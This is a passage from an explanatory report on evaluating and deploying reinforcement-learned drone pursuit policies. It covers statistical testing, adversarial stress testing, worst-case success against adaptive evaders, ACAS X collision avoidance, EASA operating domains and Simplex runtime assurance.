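Running both policies on the same episodes can reduce the number of episodes needed to compare them. *ScanDreamer* (2026), a study of drone navigation, tested every policy on the same 1,560 episodes and counted those in which only one of two policies succeeded. Suppose two pursuers fly the same 200 episodes and succeed in 70 and 60 percent of them. If only the first succeeds in 25 episodes and only the second in 5, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points. With separate sets of 200 episodes, the margin would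 be about 9 points. The benefit is smaller if the evader reacts to its pursuer, because chases that start the same way soon diverge.

These intervals apply only to the population that the episodes came from. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) explicitly defines the interval as an estimate of average performance over a stated distribution of environments. A narrow interval from tests against evaders at 10 m/s therefore does not establish how well the policy performs against evaders at 15 m/s.

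### One network or a training method

Training starts from random network settings and uses random episodes, so repeated runs produce different policies. Testing one trained network over ten thousand episodes can measure its performance precisely, but doesn't show how well a network from another run would do.

Evaders trained in the same way can perform about equally against one pursuer and very differently against another. *AgilePE* trained two this way, against opponents drawn evenly from a pool of past ones, and tested each over 128 episodes. Pure pursuit kept them in view for an average of 37.6 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 26.8 points between the two, which means about 19 percent for one and 57 percent for the other. A rule that steers by the target's direction relative to the pursuer's own body kept each in view about 66 percent of the time.

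Success rates also vary between training runs for robot arms. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), four training runs with the same method and the same 50 demonstrations produced policies that succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 trials. A researcher who had trained only the second policy could have reported a 90 percent success rate.

Comparing two training methods takes roughly 16 × (σ/δ)² runs per method, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference the researcher wants to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to language-model training, where σ was about 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point improvement would take 16 runs per method, and a 2-point improvement about 99.

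A few training runs can agree by luck. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for reinforcement learning, the confidence interval on two tasks was narrower after three runs than after 20, because the first three happened to give similar results. A Wilson interval can be used to estimate the success rate across training runs, with each run counted as one trial. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), a learning method reached the second phase of its task in all 50 runs, so the interval for the chance that a new run would do the same was 92.9 to 100 percent. With three successes in three runs, the lower limit would be 44 percent.

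*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that a claim about how a robot hand handles unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. Similarly, Gavin and Bronz ran 10,000 episodes against each of five evaders, but a claim about evaders in general would rest on a sample of only five, which were not randomly selected.

Which sample to enlarge depends on the claim. Someone who plans to fly one particular network needs more episodes with that network. Someone recommending a training method needs more training runs, and someone predicting performance against unfamiliar opponents needs more kinds of opponent.

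### Random opponents and deliberate searches

Drawing test opponents at random gives an unbiased estimate of a policy's average success rate over their distribution, but it is a poor way to find rare failures. If a weakness appears in one episode in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random episodes will miss it about nine times in ten. An intelligent opponent could look for that weakness and exploit it every time.

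*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur. A method designed for one aim may be unsuitable for another.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) starts with a simulator and a model of how probable each random event is. A learning program then controls those events. It receives a large reward for causing a failure and a penalty that grows with the system's distance from failure. It also receives the logarithm of each event's probability as a reward, which steers it toward more probable sequences of events.

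Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype system that warns pilots of collisions. The program controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no warning to follow. It searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near-collision in 18. In some of these, the aircraft crossed altitudes during the five seconds before a pilot responded to a warning. Others required a pilot to first manoeuvre against the warning, which pilots don't normally do.

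The 18 percent is how often the search succeeded, not how often the system fails. A different version of the system had about 1.7 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters in a random sample of nearly six million. The other 82 encounters in the search do not prove that the system was safe in them. Lee and colleagues note that a near-collision may have been impossible in those encounters, or the search may have failed to find one.

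Such searches also tend to find failures that no controller could have avoided, and to find the same type repeatedly. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) explain both problems in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge of driving into the search. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) makes a similar criticism of failure searches in general and recommends estimating the whole distribution of failures instead.

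Lee and colleagues' differential version addresses the problem of unavoidable failures. It runs the tested system and a baseline in parallel and looks for events in which only the tested system fails. In a chase, if a hand-designed pursuer catches an evader that the learned pursuer failed to catch from the same starting position, then the evader was catchable and the learned pursuer's failure is a real weakness.

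Adaptive stress testing is hard to apply to pursuit mainly because it needs a model of how likely each evasive move is. Air traffic records can supply this for ordinary pilots, but an intruder chooses its moves to escape, so it may use a move every time that is rare in the records.

Training a fresh opponent against the frozen policy avoids this difficulty, because it requires only the opponent's physical limits and aim. In game theory, the strategy that does best against a fixed policy is called a best response, and the policy's performance against it measures the policy's exploitability. Calculating this exactly is impractical in large games, so *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) approximates the best response with search and reinforcement learning. Its estimates converged to the exact value in small games, and in a large game the method learned to exploit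 an agent built with AlphaZero, a self-play program for board games.

Freezing the policy also makes it simpler to train the new opponent. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) explains, for a bluffing game, that the fixed policy becomes part of an unchanging environment, so training the opponent is an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

To test a pursuer, researchers would fix the evader's physical limits, train several new evaders from different random starts against the frozen pursuer, and select the one that escapes most often. They would then measure the pursuer's success rate against that evader on new episodes, because the lowest of several noisy rates is usually an underestimate. Repeating this at higher speed and acceleration limits would give a second degradation curve to compare with the one from randomly drawn opponents.

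If the pursuer catches the selected evader in 30 percent of episodes, its worst-case success rate at those limits is at most about 30 percent, whatever its average against other evaders. The true worst case could be lower, since a better evader may exist. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) likewise treats its results as lower bounds on how exploitable its policies are. If the pursuer catches every new evader, the test shows only that this amount of training found no weakness, so a report should state how much training the evaders received.

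How thoroughly testers search for attackers can also change which policy looks safer. In the Diplomacy study, when the attackers came from only a few attempts, two of the new training methods produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained on recorded games. The advantage was less clear against the best attackers the researchers could find. Adversarial training in Go shows that a determined search can reveal a lot about even a very strong policy. Gavin and Bronz, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, and *AgilePE* all tested pursuers against evaders from their training experiments, but none reports training a new evader against a pursuer that had finished training.

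## Deploying a policy when the opponent's ability is unknown

Developers test a policy mainly to decide whether to put it into use. The usual case for doing so runs as follows:

1. The policy succeeds often in tests.
2. The tests resemble the conditions of use.
3. The mix of opponents will stay as it is.
4. Therefore, the policy will succeed often in use.

Developers can establish the claim about test results by running enough episodes and stating what counts as a success. They will find it harder to show that the tests resemble deployment or that the mix of opponents will stay the same, because both depend partly on what opponents decide to do.

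### Opponents that respond to the policy

Some differences between tests and real use do not depend on the opponent's intentions. Gavin and Bronz did not simulate the detection and tracking of the evader, kept the arena free of obstacles and confined the evader to a central zone. They call these strong assumptions that affect the practical relevance of their results. Developers can narrow such differences by adding trees, wind or an imperfect camera to the simulator, and can check these additions against measurements because trees and wind do not react to the pursuer.

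Someone trying to fly a drone past a defence has a reason to look for whatever the defence handles worst. Records of past intruders are therefore less useful than records of past weather, which doesn't react to what people do about it. Past intruders chose their tactics against the defences of the time, and a new pursuer gives later intruders a reason to change theirs. Even if the mix of intruders matches the records when a policy enters use, the policy itself can cause that mix to change.

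The mix of intruder tactics can shift even if no intruder plans it. If 90 percent of intruders fly like the potential-field evader in Gavin and Bronz's study, and 2.5 percent fly like each of the four learned evaders, the team trained only against the potential-field evader would catch 61 percent of all intruders. If new intruders then copy the ones that got away, so that each tactic's share of the next wave equals its share of the current wave's escapes, that team would catch only 18 percent after five waves. The catch rate of the strongest team trained by PFSP (self-play against a pool of past opponents) would fall from 88 to 83 percent. Real intruders would copy each other less faithfully, but the catch rate would still tend to fall as long as successful tactics spread.

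### Average and worst-case success

A policy's average success rate is the sum of its rates against each opponent, each weighted by how often it appears. The table applies four sets of weights to the five evaders in Gavin and Bronz's study. In the middle two columns, one evader makes up 90 percent of the mix and the others 2.5 percent each. The combined rule is the strongest hand-designed controller in that study.

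| Pursuers | Equal weights (%) | Mostly potential field (%) | Mostly the strongest evader (%) | Opponent picks the evader (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly trained | 31.2 | 60.9 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Combined rule | 52.6 | 69.5 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| PFSP | 87.6 | 88.0 | 88.3 | 76.9 |

The last column gives the pursuers' lowest figure against any of the five evaders, so no weighting of the evaders can produce a lower average. An opponent that knows the pursuers' weakness can reduce the average to that figure by using that evader every time.

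The choice of evader also depends on the opponent's goal. The PFSP team's 76.9 percent result is against the evader with velocity commands, which often crashed on its own, so an opponent that needs its drone to survive would choose the evader that commands thrust and rotation directly. The team caught that evader in 88.4 percent of episodes, and it crashed on its own in another 0.3 percent. If those crashes count as successes, the team's worst case against such an opponent would be 88.7 percent.

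Someone choosing between these three teams does not need to know the mix. The PFSP team caught every evader more often than the combined rule did, and the combined rule caught every evader more often than the narrowly trained team, so no weighting can change their order. For other controllers in the same study, the choice depends on the criterion:

| Pursuers | Equal weights (%) | Opponent picks the evader (%) |
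|---|---|---|
| PFSP, velocity commands | 55.7 | 17.7 |
| Combined rule | 52.6 | 20.0 |
| Learned against the newest rivals | 50.9 | 22.5 |

Ranking the controllers by their worst-case results reverses their ranking by average. The differences are only a few points and might change with new training runs, but with the same data, a buyer who compares averages could choose a different controller from one who compares worst cases.

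The worst case is the better guide if opponents can watch the defence, try several approaches and share what they learn. It is too pessimistic for a site where most intruders are stray hobbyists, since few of them would know the best tactic or be able to fly it. If a defender cannot tell which situation applies, reporting the success rate for several mixes of opponents is more informative than choosing one mix.

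Changing the weights does not help with an opponent outside the table. Suppose one intruder in five is of an untested kind, and the rest are an equal mix of the five evaders. The PFSP team's overall catch rate could range from 70 percent, if it catches none of the untested kind, to 90 percent, if it catches all of them. Every evader in the table has the same physical limits as the pursuers, so any intruder with a higher top speed is of an untested kind, and the 76.9 percent is not a lower limit on the catch rate against it.

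### A fielded policy and its model of other aircraft

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its developers optimised its policy in advance for encounters with aircraft they did not control. Unlike an opponent, the other pilot also wants to avoid a collision, and often has a compatible system that coordinates with ACAS X. The assumptions behind deployment should therefore be much safer than in a chase.

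TCAS, the previous collision avoidance system for aircraft, projects both aircraft along straight lines and applies hand-written rules. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both carry it and their pilots comply. But it can perform badly when aircraft don't behave as it assumes. Katz, Moss and colleagues cite this as a factor in the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, where one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. TCAS also suited the traffic of the 1990s, but as traffic grew and the mix of encounters changed, it gave too many unnecessary alerts.

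ACAS X replaces the rules with a table. In the version that gives vertical advisories, each entry corresponds to a combination of relative altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft meet horizontally. The entry lists an expected penalty for each possible advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest. The developers calculated these penalties by working backwards from the moment of a possible collision. They assumed that the other aircraft accelerates at random, following a bell curve centred on zero, so gentle changes are common and violent ones rare. A collision carries a large penalty and an alert a small one, so the system tolerates a little risk to avoid constant warnings.

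To test the system, developers used separate models of how aircraft behave near each other, based on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Few developers of pursuit policies could draw on nearly as much data to show that their tests resemble real use. Even so, the measured risk depended heavily on which encounters they simulated. Lee and colleagues report that in three simulated sets, one version of ACAS X had 1.7, 3.6 and 187 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, where a near-collision means coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. ACAS X ranked ahead of TCAS on all three sets, with 20, 17 and 54 percent fewer near-collisions, even though its own rate varied about a hundredfold.

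Lee and colleagues also searched for failures of prototype versions, including in situations that the statistical model treats as very unlikely. In some failures, two aircraft were flying level at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerated towards the other's altitude just before they passed. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first advisory. In that time, an aircraft accelerating vertically at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity moves 31 metres, about the vertical distance that defines a near-collision. Other failures combined a fast turn by one aircraft with a rapid descent by the other.

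The researchers considered such manoeuvres extremely rare, and the sudden ones even rarer than their model predicted. The designers could make ACAS X react earlier to guard against them, but pilots would then get more unnecessary alerts. Accepting a rare failure in return for fewer alerts is reasonable when pilots are not trying to cause it. The same finding would be much more serious for a pursuer, because an evading drone could make a sudden last-moment manoeuvre in every encounter.

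Searches with three aircraft found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages from one another and flew at the same vertical speed, so they gained no separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues then searched for near-collisions that happened with only one of the two systems. They ran one search for each system, using 2,700 starting situations and keeping the ten highest-scoring paths from each, or 27,000 paths per search. They found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. ACAS X waits longer before alerting, which avoids needless warnings but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. A policy that is safer overall can therefore do worse than its predecessor in some situations.

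The system can also be checked without assuming how often pilots take any particular action. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lets the other aircraft change its path at any moment within fixed bounds, and treats every position it could reach as unsafe. Such a proof covers both rare and deliberate manoeuvres, but only within those bounds. If the opponent's agility is unknown, nobody knows where to set the bounds, and very wide ones would leave few manoeuvres that count as safe.

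### Declared operating limits

Developers can state the conditions for which they have evidence, often called the operating envelope. For a pursuer, these might include the evader's top speed and acceleration, the size of the arena and the quality of the sensors.

Such a statement is central to European aviation guidance on approving machine learning. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define an operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system should work as intended, and a more detailed operational design domain for the part that uses machine learning. Applicants should also gather data that match the design domain, monitor whether the system stays within it during use, and detect inputs unlike those the model was built for.

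The permitted range of one condition can depend on the value of another. A developer could therefore declare that a pursuer handles fast evaders only if they accelerate slowly. Listing the two ranges separately would imply that it handles every combination. EASA also allows the design domain to be wider than the operational domain in exceptional cases, if this improves performance. Developers could likewise train a pursuit policy against evaders somewhat faster than any they intend it to face.

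The second issue does not cover reinforcement learning, which produced most of the pursuers discussed here. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement, with comments open until August. EASA (2026) still described the third issue as proposed in a paper for a conference that September. The paper also suggests questions regulators could ask applicants, such as where the operational domain ends, what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the operator will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment.

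These questions are hard to answer. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on how to define the domains. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, identifies a more basic difficulty in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*: systems that learn lack the engineering principles that guide conventional design.

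Pursuit adds two problems. First, a defender cannot make an intruder slow down to stay within a declared limit, whereas an airline can keep an aircraft on the ground when the weather exceeds its limits. The declared limit can only warn the defender not to rely on the pursuer, which helps if another defence is available. Second, most tactics cannot be given a numerical range as speed and acceleration can. A declaration that covers evaders up to 10 m/s does not establish whether the pursuer can handle feints, and a list of tested tactics cannot include one that nobody has thought of.

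### Detecting an unfamiliar opponent

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that design, testing and verification never cover every condition a computer-controlled machine will meet, because some are conditions nobody anticipated. It recommends safeguards that act while the system is running, starting with a monitor that compares what the system observes with what its developers prepared it for.

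A pursuit monitor has very little time. When Gavin and Bronz's PFSP team caught the strongest evader, the capture took about 2.9 seconds on average. A monitor could flag a speed above the declared limit as soon as the sensors measured it, but it could detect unusual acceleration only after the evader had turned, and an unusual tactic only after the evader had carried out enough of it. An evader can also hide its top speed by flying slowly at first.

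A more sensitive monitor produces more false alarms. Suppose it checks for unfamiliar behaviour 100 times a second, and each check has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, 63 percent of ten-second chases would include at least one. Reducing this to 1 percent would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 checks. The monitor could instead require several alarms in a row, but that would delay its response.

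An unfamiliar opponent may be easy to beat. In Gavin and colleagues' small arena, the learned pursuer usually caught a hovering evader, although it had trained only against one that was learning to escape. A monitor that stopped the chase whenever the evader hovered would have prevented most of those catches. A useful monitor has to predict failure rather than detect novelty, and learning to do so requires examples of failures against opponents of the relevant kind.

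### Switching to a simpler controller

An alarm is of little use unless it triggers a response. In the Simplex architecture, the best-known form of run-time assurance, a decision module switches from a high-performance but unverified controller to a simpler backup with proven safety. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one way to decide when to switch. In each control cycle, the module checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe if it took over after the unverified controller had acted for one more interval. If so, the unverified controller stays in charge. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately. The system then stays safe indefinitely, provided that it was recoverable at the start and that the backup and decision module keep working.

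*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a preset manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. Unlike an opponent, the ground does not react to the aircraft, so engineers can calculate the last moment at which the manoeuvre will work.

The same approach could prevent many crashes in pursuit, because walls do not move either. A backup that brakes in time could turn some of the narrowly trained team's crashes into timeouts or second attempts. But the safety guarantee covers only staying in the air, not catching the evader. The table shows how possible backups and two learned teams performed against the strongest evader in Gavin and Bronz's study.

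| Pursuers | Catch (%) | Timeout (%) | Pursuer crashes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly trained | 3.5 | 11.9 | 84.3 |
| PFSP | 88.4 | 3.4 | 7.7 |
| Potential field | 0.5 | 96.6 | 1.8 |
| Fast-response navigation | 2.9 | 27.1 | 69.7 |
| Combined rule | 20.0 | 40.2 | 39.5 |

The potential-field controller is the safest backup, but it almost never catches this evader. Replacing the narrowly trained policy with the combined rule would raise the catch rate by 16.5 points and cut pursuer crashes by more than half, but replacing the PFSP policy with the same rule would lower the catch rate by 68.4 points. Switching improves the catch rate only against opponents that the backup catches more often than the policy does, and an alarm about unfamiliar behaviour does not identify those opponents. In these tests, a single controller flew each chase from start to finish. A backup that took over partway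 would start from whatever position the policy had reached, which could make its task harder.

Switching to pure pursuit would work well in some known cases. In Gavin and colleagues' large arena, pure pursuit always caught the hovering evader that the learned pursuer usually failed to catch. A stationary target is easy to recognise, so a simple switch could recover most of the lost catches, though an evader that only paused might exploit it. The fixed-wing drone of van Hamersveld and colleagues could also switch to pure pursuit for fast targets that fly straight, since pure pursuit did better than the learned policy against them. Both switches rely on weaknesses that testing had already revealed, and no such results are available for an unknown opponent.

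The two controllers can also fail together. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicating a component does not protect against design faults, so backups should use different algorithms or sensors. A hand-written pursuit rule is a different algorithm, but it often uses the same camera and estimate of the target's motion as the policy. When a sharp turn makes that estimate wrong, switching controllers does not correct it.

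Later designs relax some of the original requirements. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof of the backup's safety with checks during operation. In their simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Using such checks against an intruder would again require a limit on what the intruder can do. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) considers pairing a controller trained by reinforcement learning with a conventional backup, and notes that making the backup safe may reduce its performance. This loss is greatest in the traditional design, where the backup stays in control permanently after a switch. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, allow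 control to return to the neural network and retrain it during use to make it safer. Their tests included steering a ground rover around obstacles and controlling an artificial pancreas.

### Adapting and testing after deployment

Retraining could also help a pursuit policy adapt to new opponents, but rarely during a chase, which ends after a few seconds and a handful of manoeuvres. There is more time between encounters. Gavin and Bronz's training took about five and a half hours on one machine, so a defender could add a newly observed evader to the training pool and have an updated policy the next day.

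That evader is hard to simulate. A recording of one chase shows how the intruder moved against one pursuer, but not how it would respond to a pursuer that behaved differently. If the simulated evader repeats the recorded path, the policy may learn little beyond how to intercept an evader on that path. An intruder could also mislead an adaptive policy by repeating one tactic until the policy adjusts to it, then switching to another.

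Every update also weakens the existing evidence, because the earlier tests were run on the old policy. The updated policy may have lost skills against older opponents, as happened in some self-play runs. EASA's second issue avoids this problem by covering only models that stay fixed after approval. A defender who wants both adaptation and reliable evidence would have to repeat every test after each update, including those against opponents the old policy already handled.

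Testing can continue even if the policy stays fixed. The developers of ACAS X flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests, which revealed several performance problems. They then evaluated the system for nine months on flights across the United States and found that its traffic alerts and tracking needed further changes. Both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a record of every advisory that tells a pilot to manoeuvre, and researchers and regulators collect these records to look for problems. Katz and colleagues write that records from TCAS helped the developers of ACAS X greatly reduce unwanted alerts.

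Monitoring works well in aviation partly because there is so much traffic. Jet airliners fly more than 75 million hours a year, whereas a protected site might see only a few intruders. If a pursuer caught 88 percent of intruders in testing but its true success rate has since fallen to 60 percent, it still has about a one in six chance of catching at least eight of the next ten, so the defender could easily miss the decline. The records are also incomplete. A collision avoidance system broadcasts nothing about an encounter in which it failed to issue a needed advisory, and a site's records omit intruders its sensors missed.

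Defenders can gather more evidence by staging intrusions in which skilled pilots or newly trained evaders try to beat the current policy. This could reveal a weakness before an intruder finds it. But these tests are limited by the speed and agility of the available drones, so they can't show how the policy would perform against an intruder with a better drone.
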